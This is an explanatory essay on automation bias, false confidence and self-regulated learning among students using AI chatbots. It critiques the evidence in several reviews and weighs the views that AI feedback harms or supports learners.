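# Automation bias and false confidence from immediate AI feedback in education

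## Self-regulated learning, confidence and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, and so to miss the system's errors. Much of the early research dealt with pilots and their instruments. Since chatbots reached schools and universities, researchers have also applied the term to students, often together with false confidence, which is confidence greater than a student's unaided performance warrants. The combined claim is that students who rely heavily on AI learning tools regulate their own learning less, because they trust the output and because instant feedback makes them feel they know more than they do. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), for example, takes this claim from a systematic review by Goyal (2025). Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on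 Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite annual surveys in which the share of UK undergraduates using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026.

A hypothetical student, Ruth, is building a to-do list that runs in the browser for a web programming course. She asks the course chatbot for the code for a button that deletes an entry, pastes in the function, and tries it on her one test entry, which disappears. She feels she has understood deletion and goes on to the next step. But the function deletes by position in the full list. Once a user filters the list to show only unfinished tasks, the third entry on the screen may be the seventh in the full list, and the button will remove the wrong one.

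Ruth accepted the output, felt sure, and stopped checking both the code and her own understanding of it. These tend to happen together, but they can happen separately. If she had tested the function on a filtered list and had the chatbot fix it, the program would work, but she might still be unable to write it herself. Her confidence might be justified if she had worked through the function line by line.

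*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 college students through a real course and coded separately how they asked a chatbot for help and how they used its replies. Asking for a direct answer and pasting it in counted as passive, while asking for a hint or asking the chatbot to confirm a hypothesis counted as constructive. The most reliant of the nine possible combinations of asking and using accounted for 44% of the exchanges. The students' survey answers linked this reliance to trouble breaking a problem down into specific gaps in their knowledge, which is a difficulty with managing their own learning as well as with using the software.

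### The cycle of self-regulated learning

Self-regulated learning means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own study, then reflecting on the result. The standard description comes from the educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman. *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner* (Zimmerman, 2002) treats it as a process that learners direct for themselves, not a mental ability, and divides it into three phases. In the forethought phase, learners set goals and choose a strategy, drawing on their beliefs about whether the effort will be worthwhile. In the performance phase, they carry out the strategy and monitor their progress. In the self-reflection phase, they compare the result with a standard, look for the cause of their success or failure, and react by changing their method or avoiding the subject.

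Zimmerman gives the example of Tracy, a high school student with a mathematics exam in two weeks. She has no goal beyond doing as well as she can, plans no study time and ends up cramming. She cannot gauge how well prepared she is. When things go badly, she blames a lack of mathematical ability. If she sees that lack as fixed, she has little reason to plan differently next time. Had she blamed her solution strategy, she would have had a reason to try another. Zimmerman calls the process cyclical because students' reflection on one attempt shapes their forethought for the next.

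Tracy also avoids asking for help, for fear of looking stupid. A chatbot may well remove that obstacle. It can also set a study plan, choose a method and evaluate the result. The question of how much of this a learner should hand over predates AI. Zimmerman argued that even if teachers could make up for every student's limitations throughout the school day, their help could undermine the student's growing ability to self-regulate, which he thought was the most important part of the learning.

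### Monitoring and control

Within this cycle, false confidence would damage the monitoring step, in which the learner judges how well she understands or has performed. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe how that judgment guides study. They distinguish an object level, where learning and remembering happen, from a meta level, which holds a continually updated model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, which then controls the object level by starting, continuing or stopping its activity.

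A student preparing for an exam first decides how well she needs to know each item, allowing for what she expects to forget. Nelson and Narens call this target the norm of study. She then studies the item and judges how well she knows it, repeating both steps, perhaps with a different strategy, until she judges that she has reached the target.

Learners stop studying when they judge that they have mastered the material, but their actual mastery may be much lower. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting it 100% right. On the later test, they recalled 49%. The students had only one study period per item, so the figure may overstate the problem in ordinary revision, but it shows that even without AI, students can sincerely believe they have finished learning material when they will remember far less than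 they expect.

Such errors arise because learners cannot inspect their own knowledge directly. They infer its strength from cues, such as how easily something comes to mind at the moment. Right after study, the answer may still be in short-term memory, and the learner mistakes that for lasting knowledge. Predictions made after a delay are more accurate. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, report from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that predictions made some time after study correlated 0.75 with later performance, against 0.42 for predictions made immediately. They also point to experiments indicating that people's monitoring of their own learning affects what they choose to study and for how long, and that those choices affect how much they learn. Restudying based on inaccurate predictions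 may bring little gain or even do harm, according to *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of research on these predictions.

The link is weaker in practice than the model suggests. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* gives the example of people who rate 40 of 60 items as poorly learned but are reluctant to restudy all 40 because they want to save effort. Ruth might move on because she believes she understands deletion, or she might know that she doesn't and want to finish by six. Only the first is false confidence, and a log of her clicks would look the same in both cases. So a finding that students check less when they have a chatbot does not by itself show what they believe they know.

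### Automation bias and overreliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it. These definitions come from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators, and one of their experiments shows both errors.

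*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for action. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six further events, the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

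The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Knowing that a system is fallible evidently does not make people check it. Automation bias can also accompany a net gain in performance. Despite the errors, the aided students gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group.

In the classroom, a student makes an omission error when a chatbot proofreading an essay misses a wrong date and the student does not reread the paragraph. Ruth's delete function is an example of a commission error. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and knew how to read them, but a beginner who accepts a wrong explanation may have had nothing to check it against. In that case, the problem is ignorance more than bias. People can also trust a system too little. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) apply this research to AI tutors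 in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, and discuss automation bias alongside algorithm aversion, the habit of giving up on a system after seeing it make a mistake.

If the chatbot's function had been correct, Ruth would not have accepted an error, so there would be no automation bias, but she still would not have written a delete function herself. This is also overreliance, which means using AI help where it leads to errors or takes away practice that the learner needs. Hossain and Nawmi trace these two concerns to different research traditions. Researchers who study decision support test whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In academic writing there is often no single correct answer, so the concern is what students become able to do over months and years. Jin and colleagues similarly distinguish research on critical thinking, where the student's job is to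 catch bad output, from research on self-regulation, where the danger is that students lose control of their own learning.

The remedy depends on this distinction. A more accurate chatbot lets fewer errors through, but it doesn't restore lost practice, and students may hand over more work to it. The higher total in Skitka's experiment is what matters for a flight crew, whereas a course is meant to build a skill that remains when the aid is gone. In *Self-regulated Learning*, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) explain why being shown is a poor substitute for doing. Retrieving something from memory makes it easier to recall later than studying it again does. They give the example of an airline life vest, where putting one on and inflating it once would prepare a passenger better than any number of demonstrations by the cabin crew.

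Learners do not need practice in every task they delegate. Hossain and Nawmi distinguish students who outsource the ideas and the argument from those who delegate surface tasks and do the thinking themselves. Whether Ruth has relied too much on AI depends on whether the course set out to teach her deletion.

### Two kinds of immediate response

"Immediate feedback" is used loosely in this field for both feedback on an attempt and answers on request. Feedback on an attempt responds to work the learner has already done. For example, Ruth writes her own function, submits it and finds out within a second that it fails on a filtered list. An answer on request is a solution or explanation that she gets before she has tried. Both are instant, but only feedback on an attempt leaves her with work of her own as some evidence of what she can do.

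People judge their own knowledge poorly when the answer is in front of them. Bjork and colleagues describe two biases that result. Hindsight bias is the feeling of having known something all along once the information is available. Foresight bias is the expectation of being able to produce the answer later, and it arises because the answer is present during study but absent at test. The risk is greatest when the answer seems natural alongside the question, but the question alone would have brought other answers to mind. Clear, well-worded chatbot replies plausibly seem natural in this way most of the time. This does not show that quick feedback on a learner's attempt has the same effect, which is a question for experiments on feedback timing.

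Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, observe that people celebrate these tools for "instant assistance and personalized feedback". The same chatbot can provide either, depending on what the student types, and some replies combine them. For example, a student who pastes in broken code and gets it back repaired learns that her attempt failed, but she also receives the solution, so she never makes a second attempt. A study of "AI feedback" is hard to interpret if it doesn't report which of these its participants received.

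### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely a learner's confidence matches actual performance. By the definition that Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right on about 70% of them. The simplest measure subtracts one average from another:

bias = mean confidence − proportion correct

Bias is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Learners must give their confidence as a percentage for this to work because, as Fraundorf and colleagues note, an answer like "somewhat confident" has no definite score. Researchers apply the same formula to AI models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, a bias of +0.09.

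Suppose Ruth takes a ten-question quiz with the chatbot open. She gets nine right, and her average confidence is 95%, so her bias is 0.95 − 0.90 = +0.05, which is close to perfect calibration. A week later she takes a similar quiz unaided. She gets five right with an average confidence of 90%, so her bias is 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40.

Ruth's confidence has hardly changed, but her score has nearly halved. Her estimate of 95% in the first session was a good prediction of what she and the chatbot would score together. It was far off as an estimate of what she could do alone, but nobody had asked her for that. Koch argues more generally that AI puts visible output between competence and self-assessment, so two people can turn in identical work and differ radically in how well they understand it. Whether AI users are reported as well or badly calibrated therefore depends on which performance they were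 judging.

Ruth's bias of +0.40 does not show that the chatbot made her overconfident either. A week's forgetting would lower anyone's score, and the students who studied without AI until they felt certain recalled 49%, so large gaps between confidence and recall can occur without it. To attribute the bias to the chatbot, an experimenter would need a second group that studied the same material without it, took the same unaided test and showed a smaller bias.

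Bias doesn't measure discrimination, also called resolution, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If Ruth gave 90% to all ten unaided answers, her discrimination was zero. If she gave 98% to the five right ones and 82% to the five wrong ones, her average would still be 90% and her bias still +0.40, but she would know which five to restudy.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that reducing average overconfidence need not make confidence better at distinguishing correct decisions from wrong ones. Across 554 decisions by the AI model GPT-4.1, the model's raw confidence averaged 97%, while 53% of the decisions were correct. A statistical correction lowered average confidence to 53% and brought the bias to almost zero. The chance that a correct decision had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork, was 0.64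 before the correction and 0.62 after it. Similarly, a student who hears that she is overconfident and lowers every confidence rating to 50% may remove her bias, but she will know no more about what she needs to study.

Scores need to be interpreted as carefully as confidence. Yan and colleagues distinguish performance, which is what someone achieves during a task with whatever support is available, from learning, a lasting change that the person can use independently. Researchers usually measure learning with an unaided test, taken without AI. They often express the difference between two groups as a standardized effect (written d, g or SD), which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. An effect of 0.7 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher group did better than about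 76% of the lower group. Yan and colleagues cite an effect of this size (g = 0.7) from a meta-analysis of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools in education, and they think it probably reflects success on the immediate task more than learning.

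## What the systematic reviews report and what it rests on

### The trail back to Goyal

The fullest version of the combined claim is one sentence in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026). It says that overreliance on AI tools in education goes with weaker self-regulation through automation bias, false confidence from immediate feedback and reduced reflective monitoring, and that the effects are stronger "among slower or less confident learners". Its only cited source is the systematic review by Goyal (2025). The revised paper, retitled *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, mentions only novices in its passage on metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking).

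Goyal's *AI as a Cognitive Partner* is an eight-page article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. Žnidarič and colleagues list it as a review of 18 studies on AI and students' critical thinking. Repeated searches did not turn up the article, so it is unknown how Goyal looked for studies, whether Goyal graded their quality, and which of the 18 support which part of the claim. This matters most for false confidence, because some of the studies may have compared students' confidence with their scores on an unaided test, or their authors may only have warned that overconfidence could happen.

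The nearest substitute is OwnYourAI's *AI as a Cognitive Partner*, a summary on the website of a company that sells help with adopting AI. It opens with what appears to be Goyal's abstract, which states that AI supports learning and the development of self-regulation, but that overdependence on it lowers problem-solving skill and metacognitive thinking. Žnidarič and colleagues were collecting harms, and their sentence on self-regulation includes only the claim about overdependence.

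The rest of the summary partly supports their sentence. It includes warnings that overdependence can lead to complacency and compromise self-regulation, and that students may overestimate their performance. But it attributes the overestimation to biases in how students judge their own abilities. Instant feedback appears separately, in a table comparing AI with traditional teaching, which contrasts it with teachers' delayed and more general comments. The summary doesn't mention slower or less confident learners. A marketing page can leave out a great deal, so the full article may contain both points.

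The abstract also mentions automated tutoring and adaptive testing, which mostly give feedback on a student's attempt. If Goyal's point about false confidence came from studies of such tools, it would be weak evidence about students who ask a chatbot for the answer.

Žnidarič and colleagues also describe Goyal's evidence inconsistently. In the sentence on self-regulation, they call the article a review of "empirical and longitudinal studies". They cite it in one other place among conceptual accounts of overconfidence, and in another as behavioral research on how people defer to AI advice. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, could show whether self-regulation declines after students take up AI. But when Žnidarič and colleagues did their own search for evidence of harm from AI, they found only one-time studies, two of which had additional parts lasting some weeks.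 The longitudinal studies Goyal reviewed may have dealt with older tutoring software, or they may not have found harm.

The remark about novices has other sources, which are no firmer. In the first version of their review, Žnidarič and colleagues write that instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to monitor their understanding, which creates an illusion of understanding, especially in novices. They cite four works for this, and by their own description none is an experiment. Their reference list marks the work by Jose and colleagues as an opinion article, and the one by Melisa and colleagues is a review of 19 studies. Elsewhere they place Rothinam and colleagues among systematic and scoping reviews, and Singh and colleagues among position papers and integrative reviews.

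At least one primary study, cited in *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (2025), does point towards weaker learners. Prather and colleagues found that AI tools can worsen novice programmers' metacognitive difficulties, especially those of low performers. There is no evidence that Goyal drew on this study. Low performance also differs from slowness or low confidence, since slow students can do well and low performers can be very confident.

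### A search for harm

Žnidarič and colleagues say openly that they were looking for harm. They included a paper only if it dealt at least partly with negative effects, and they present the result as an upper bound on the potential risk, without weighing harms against benefits. This is a reasonable way to find out what might go wrong, but it doesn't show how many students will be harmed or whether AI helps them learn.

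The revised version covers 937 papers, the great majority on older technology such as phones, television and social media. Only 90 come from the search on AI. Of those, 21 are empirical and 69 are reviews, theory and argument.

To find the AI papers, the authors searched Scopus in June 2025 for papers whose titles mention AI and whose title, abstract or keywords contain one of five phrases: "cognitive debt", "cognitive offloading", "cognitive reserve", "digital dementia" or "digital amnesia". They kept seven of the 21 results, added eight other papers that they considered relevant, and then followed citations forwards and backwards from these 15.

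The choice of search phrases probably affected which studies the review found. Cognitive offloading (passing mental work to an outside tool) is a fairly neutral term, but an author who writes about digital dementia most likely suspects harm already. None of the five phrases includes self-regulation, metacognition, calibration or feedback, though following citations could still lead to studies of those subjects. An experiment in which a chatbot simply improved students' planning was unlikely to turn up, and the review's criteria would have excluded it anyway.

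Most of the AI studies they found are cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured AI use and thinking skills at one point in time and looked for a relationship. Such a study can't show which came first. Heavy use may weaken students' thinking, or students who already find a course hard may turn to AI more often. The remaining studies are experiments. The AI studies also rely on self-report more than the studies of older technology do.

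Self-report is a poor way to detect either automation bias or false confidence. Ruth, the student with the faulty delete button, could truthfully report on a questionnaire that she checks the chatbot's code, because she did try the button once. A researcher would learn more by planting an error in the code to see whether she catches it, or by comparing her confidence with her unaided score. Studies of students rarely include either measure.

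Research on automation bias comes largely from outside education. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 peer-reviewed studies, following the PRISMA 2020 guidelines for systematic reviews, and focuses on fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. People in these fields usually have the training to catch a wrong recommendation, which beginners often lack, so the rate at which professionals accept wrong recommendations is a weak guide to what happens in a classroom.

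Žnidarič and colleagues recorded each paper's technology, cognitive domain, sample size, age group, duration, study type and assessment methods. They did not assess risk of bias, the chance that a flaw in a study's design has distorted its result. For example, if students chose for themselves whether to use AI, those who used it may have differed from the others from the start. Without such an assessment, a weak survey and a careful randomized experiment each count as one paper in the totals.

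They also report "small-to-moderate declines" in metacognitive awareness and in the accuracy of people's judgments under excessive use, but give no figure. They define excessive use as routinely outsourcing one's reasoning, completing tasks passively and hardly evaluating oneself. Since poor self-evaluation is one of the criteria, it is partly true by definition that excessive users monitor themselves less. A fair test would define heavy use by something else, such as hours or number of requests, and measure self-monitoring separately.

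### Reviews that report gains

Sardi, Darmansyah and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion about the same outcome. Their review, *How Generative AI Influences Students’ Self-Regulated Learning and Critical Thinking Skills?*, covers 38 studies published from 2022 to 2024, selected from 3,214 documents in three databases. They report that 71.4% of studies found a positive role for AI in self-regulated learning and 62.5% found one in critical thinking. They attribute the gains in self-regulation partly to metacognitive support and adaptive feedback, whereas the claim credited to Goyal is that feedback produces false confidence.

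These percentages are vote counts, in which every study counts equally, whatever its size or quality, and a barely detectable gain counts as much as a large one. A survey in which 40 students agreed that ChatGPT helped them plan would weigh as much as a semester-long experiment with 1,000. It is also unclear whether the other 28.6% of studies, which had no positive result, found harm or no effect.

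Neither the 71.4% for self-regulation nor the 62.5% for critical thinking can be a share of all 38 studies, because the first requires a number of studies divisible by seven and the second a number divisible by eight. Sardi and colleagues must have used smaller groups, perhaps 20 of 28 studies for self-regulation and 20 of 32 for critical thinking.

Žnidarič and colleagues cite this review among their sources on harm. They use it to support the claim that gains occur mostly at lower cognitive levels while higher-order reasoning weakens under automation bias, and to define excessive use. Sardi and colleagues do caution against overreliance, so this is not a misuse of the source. But someone who read only the review of harms would not learn the result of the count on self-regulation.

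A meta-analysis avoids vote counting by averaging effect sizes. One meta-analysis puts the average gain in self-regulated learning from AI at g = 1.613, with p = 0.032. If this is right, the effect is extraordinarily large for an educational tool. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI would regulate her learning better than about 95% of students without it.

The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if AI really made no difference. At 0.032, the result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. But an effect this large would normally pass it by a very wide margin, and the fact that it only just does so means that the estimate is very imprecise. The precision can be worked out roughly from the two published numbers. Under a normal distribution, a two-sided p-value of 0.032 corresponds to an estimate 2.14 standard errors away from zero.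 So:

standard error = 1.613 / 2.14 ≈ 0.75

95% interval = 1.613 ± 1.96 × 0.75 ≈ 0.1 to 3.1

The data are compatible with both a barely noticeable effect and an implausibly large one. At the bottom of this range, the average student with AI would do better than about 56% of students without it, and at the top, better than 99.9% of them.

A standard error of 0.75 is strangely large for an average of several studies. A single experiment with 50 students in each group and an effect of this size would have a standard error of about 0.23, and combining several such experiments should make it smaller still. So either the studies were tiny or, more likely, their results conflicted sharply. If there were five studies with 100 students each, the true effect would have to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 1.7 to make the average this uncertain. In roughly one case in six, the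 effect would be negative, with AI making self-regulation worse. The average of 1.613 would then be a poor prediction of what any particular tool will do in a given course.

Žnidarič and colleagues describe two other meta-analyses with more mixed results. Wang and Fan (2025) found that ChatGPT improved learning overall, but performance tended to decline when students used it for more than about eight weeks or when it replaced their own processing of the material. Qu and colleagues (2025) found large gains overall, but smaller or negative effects on higher-order skills. Both results could be explained by overreliance that builds up and deprives students of practice in the harder parts of thinking. However, meta-analyses usually find such patterns by comparing different studies, and longer studies may also have harder tests or students who lost interest once the tool's novelty wore off. Separating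 these explanations would require randomly assigning similar students to short or long use.

### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement between reviews comes from what the reviewers were looking for. Suppose that of 100 studies, 60 report gains, 25 find no clear effect and 15 report losses. A reviewer looking only for harms will find 15 studies that show harm, while one who counts the results in each direction will report that 60% of studies are positive. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how large the average effect is or whether students used the tool differently in the studies that report losses than in those that report gains.

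Reliance on self-report can bias results in either direction. Students who worry about AI may blame it for habits they already had. Reported gains may also be misleading, because questionnaires on self-regulated learning ask students how well they plan, monitor and evaluate their work. If AI makes students overestimate how much they understand, it may well make them overestimate how well they monitor their understanding, so a high score could be a symptom of false confidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what students do, such as whether they test their code before submitting it, or by comparing students' predicted scores with their real ones.

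Results also depend on what the comparison group did. Suppose students who practice with a chatbot average 65 on an unaided test. That is ten points higher than a comparison group that had no help and averaged 55, but ten points lower than one that received a teacher's comments on every draft and averaged 75. Students in the comparison group may also have spent more or less time on the material than the chatbot users did. When a meta-analysis combines studies with different comparison groups, its average depends on which comparisons the researchers chose.

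The studies also differ in the outcome they measure and the tool they test. Some researchers score work that students produced with AI, while others test students without it. "AI" can mean a tutoring program that marks each step of a solution or a chatbot that writes the whole solution. Most of this evidence is also getting old. The review by Sardi and colleagues stops at 2024, and Žnidarič and colleagues last updated their search on AI in August 2025. Chatbots have since become far more capable, so students probably see fewer wrong answers but can also hand over more of the work.

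Finally, reviewers often cite other reviewers. Žnidarič and colleagues list eight reviews from 2024 and 2025 on how AI affects students' learning or thinking, each covering 14 to 51 studies. The counts add up to 232, but many of the same studies probably appear in several reviews, because the reviewers were searching a young field at about the same time. A reader who sees one experiment's result reported in five reviews may mistake it for five separate findings.

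The claim about false confidence has spread partly through citations of reviews and syntheses. Žnidarič and colleagues cite six works, which they describe as reviews and syntheses, to support the claim that instant AI solutions inflate people's sense of their own competence. Elsewhere they cite primary research, including a study by Fernandes and colleagues (2025) in which AI users performed better but overestimated themselves. They cite only Goyal for the specific link from immediate feedback through false confidence to weaker self-regulation.

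They found the same problem in the papers they screened. Their search on AI produced 329 candidates, and they removed 242 after closer inspection. They explain that this was mainly because many of these papers claimed a negative effect without data to support it, or simply cited earlier work.

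## Three views of what AI feedback does to learners

The loss view is that AI weakens students' self-regulation. The papers that argue this don't yet have data to support it, but it may be true, and they do describe how the harm would happen. A quick, polished answer would remove the difficulty that would have made a student check, and each answer would make her more likely to ask for the next. The support view is that students judge their own work badly without help, so a patient tutor should help them. The third view is that the same tool can have either effect, depending on whether it adds to the student's effort or replaces it.

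Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification. Several of the writers who warn most strongly about loss also recommend AI tutors, if the tutors withhold answers. The disagreement is mostly about what happens when a student facing a deadline uses an ordinary chatbot.

### The loss view

*Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning needs mental friction and that chatbots remove it. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) describes the result as a vicious cycle. A student uses a chatbot to save time, and its fluent replies give her an illusion of competence. This leads to "metacognitive laziness", Fan and colleagues' term for leaving one's planning, monitoring and revision to the tool. She outsources more and knows less, which makes her more dependent on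 the chatbot and less able to judge its answers.

Forshaw's *The Metacognition Paradox* lists four things that normally lead people to think about their own thinking: an explicit prompt, time away from the task, a sense that the situation calls for it, and feelings such as frustration or confusion. A finished answer that arrives in seconds works against all four. The student has no reason to question herself and no pause in which to do it, and nothing on the screen looks doubtful or leaves her feeling stuck.

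The loop is only as good as its separate links, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. In the case of Ruth and her delete button, they are:

1. Ruth gets a working function at once and so never feels the difficulty that would have made her check. The psychology is sound for answers that people think up themselves. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, report that answers which come to mind quickly feel more right and get less reflection. In their own two experiments, they varied how long it took people to give an answer they had already thought of, and found no effect on either. The feeling therefore seems to come from the ease of producing the answer. Ruth did not produce hers, so applying this finding to chatbots is conjecture.

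2. She accepts the function. Skitka's students did much the same with their cockpit aid, so the tendency is well established, but in people who were watching instruments, not learning a subject.

3. She takes the ease as a sign that she has learned. For study materials this is established. Lodge and Loble cite research in which polished videos led people to overestimate how much they had learned, and Favero and colleagues cite the reverse case, in which students in demanding active classes learned more than others but felt they had learned less. Web search is closer to Ruth's situation. *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines* cites a finding that people who searched online came to rate their own knowledge more highly. For chatbots, the link needs its own experiments.

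4. She stops studying deletion. Learners who think they know something well may spend less time on it, according to *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of cognitive psychology in education. This is an established tendency with known exceptions. For example, learners who are short of time may concentrate on items of medium difficulty, whatever they think of the rest.

5. By the next assignment she knows less than she would have done, and is worse placed to judge the next function. Nobody disputes that practice builds skill. Fraundorf and colleagues add that the poorest performers in a field are also the least accurate in assessing themselves. But that is a comparison between people. It does not show that one person's judgment gets worse as she falls behind.

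6. She asks sooner next time. The nearest evidence is again about search engines: people who had used them for a short period relied on them more when they met unfamiliar questions. For AI this is conjecture. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, set out a wider cycle that also takes in emotional and ethical harm, and they draw its closing connection as a dashed line because the evidence for it is weak.

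The last link also fits badly with the third. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are more likely to consult outside help when they are less confident. If the chatbot has made Ruth overconfident about deletion, she should ask about it less. In their 2025 paper, Favero and colleagues instead attribute the loop to low confidence. Students with low self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to succeed) use AI to make up for what they see as their shortcomings. They lose more confidence by avoiding the challenge, and so use AI more. One student they quote said, "I will never be better than AI".

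Both accounts could be true of Ruth. She may feel sure that she understands the function on her screen but doubt that she could write one in an empty file. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which frequent AI use raised both university students' confidence during academic tasks and their dependence on the technology. A questionnaire that asks only "How confident are you?" may therefore combine confidence in understanding the work, which rises, with confidence in doing it alone, which falls. To test the loss view, researchers need to ask about the two separately.

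A self-reinforcing loop also doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose Ruth hands over ten extra tasks this month, and each leads her to hand over an average of 0.3 more later. The ten lead to three, the three to 0.9, and the total settles at about 14. Her reliance would keep growing only if each task led to at least one more. Neither Lodge and Loble nor Favero and colleagues estimate this number, so "vicious cycle" could describe anything from a mild habit to a collapse.

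Students tend to connect reliance on AI with thinking less. In 2026, Favero and colleagues analyzed 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students at three schools in Switzerland, and 39 made this connection. "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain," one student wrote. The essay question was whether using AI changes what it means to learn, which invites this kind of answer. The essays are good evidence of these students' views on AI, but not of its effects on them.

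One reply to the loss view is that saving effort is often sensible. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) ask in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* when "lazy" becomes "resource reallocation". A student who lets a chatbot correct her commas and spends the time saved on her argument has redirected her effort. A researcher who counted how often the student checked her own punctuation would record a decline in monitoring but miss the extra work on the argument.

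Lodge and Loble accept this for one kind of work. They distinguish extraneous load, the unnecessary effort caused by confusing instructions or side tasks, from intrinsic load, the difficulty of the material itself. Handing extraneous load to AI helps because it frees limited working memory, but students who hand over intrinsic load skip the learning. Lodge and Loble expect students to hand over intrinsic load by default, since students under pressure want to finish. They cite OECD evidence that students in a European sample use AI mainly to make learning easier and more efficient.

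That answer is reasonable, but it narrows the loss view to a prediction about how most students will behave, rather than about what AI does to a mind. Commas are extraneous in a history essay but intrinsic to a lesson on punctuation, so nobody can tell from the request alone whether it does harm.

### The support view

Supporters argue that without the chatbot, students would often monitor their own learning badly, as the students in Nelson and Narens's example did. Fraundorf and colleagues describe the same problem among doctors, who may stay overconfident because they rarely hear about their mistakes. A misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic, or die. The researchers conclude that self-assessment alone is probably not enough and that people need outside feedback.

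A student who waits a week for homework comments is in a milder version of this position. Suppose Ruth writes her own delete function and makes the same mistake of counting positions in the full list. She then uses the same method in functions for editing entries and ticking them off. By the time the comments arrive, she has three functions to repair and a habit to unlearn. A tool that ran her first attempt on a filtered list would have exposed the mistake within a minute, before she repeated it.

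The two camps disagree about when feedback should come, even from a tool that never gives answers. Favero and colleagues (2025) count delayed feedback among the "desirable difficulties", conditions that slow a learner down now but help her remember later. Supporters of immediate feedback would say that a delay helps only if the student doesn't spend it practicing the error. Both could be right for different tasks.

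The larger argument for support is based on the success of one-to-one tutoring. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) makes this argument well, although it is far from approving of every use of AI. It puts the effect of a good human tutor at d ≈ 0.79, which is well below the "two sigma" (d = 2) that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom made famous in 1984 but still large for education.

Brcic and Frljic write that individual tutoring has always been in short supply. A teacher with 30 students and an hour has at most two minutes for each. They cite a system in which AI coached human tutors and improved their work for about $20 per tutor per year, but that price covers helping a human tutor rather than replacing one. They present cheap tutoring for everyone as a promise that researchers have yet to confirm.

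Research on older software partly supports the promise. An intelligent tutoring system tracks what a student knows and chooses hints and problems accordingly. Bauer, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the Hype*, cite three meta-analyses that found no significant difference in learning between such systems and human tutoring or small-group teaching. The gap between a person and a program may therefore be smaller than it seems, at least when specialists have built the program to teach.

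A tutor can also support self-regulation directly. Forshaw notes that learners rarely reflect on their thinking unless prompted, and proposes that a chatbot first ask a question like "What is your current take on this?" Chan (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, describes how AI can help in each phase of self-regulated learning. It can break a task down and draw up a schedule, spot errors, supply practice questions, and afterwards summarize the student's weaknesses, which few teachers could do for every student every evening.

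Chan also analyzed what 133 secondary students in Hong Kong wrote about AI in their own learning. The students said it helped them monitor their understanding and keep going when they were stuck, and they distinguished this from letting it think for them. They had just finished a 30-hour course that included discussion of overreliance, so the distinction may have come partly from the course.

Fraundorf and colleagues report that people sometimes avoid asking others for help even when they are unsure, because it takes time or because others may think less of them. A chatbot largely removes both concerns. The worry about being judged may be greatest for people from disadvantaged groups, who can fear confirming a stereotype. If so, the students who now get the least help would have the most to gain from a chatbot.

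But when a tutor catches every mistake, the student has no chance to notice them herself. The tutoring studies don't show whether this affects her ability to spot her own mistakes, because d ≈ 0.79 measures how much people learned about a subject. A student could learn a lot of algebra from a tutor without getting better at telling when she has misunderstood something.

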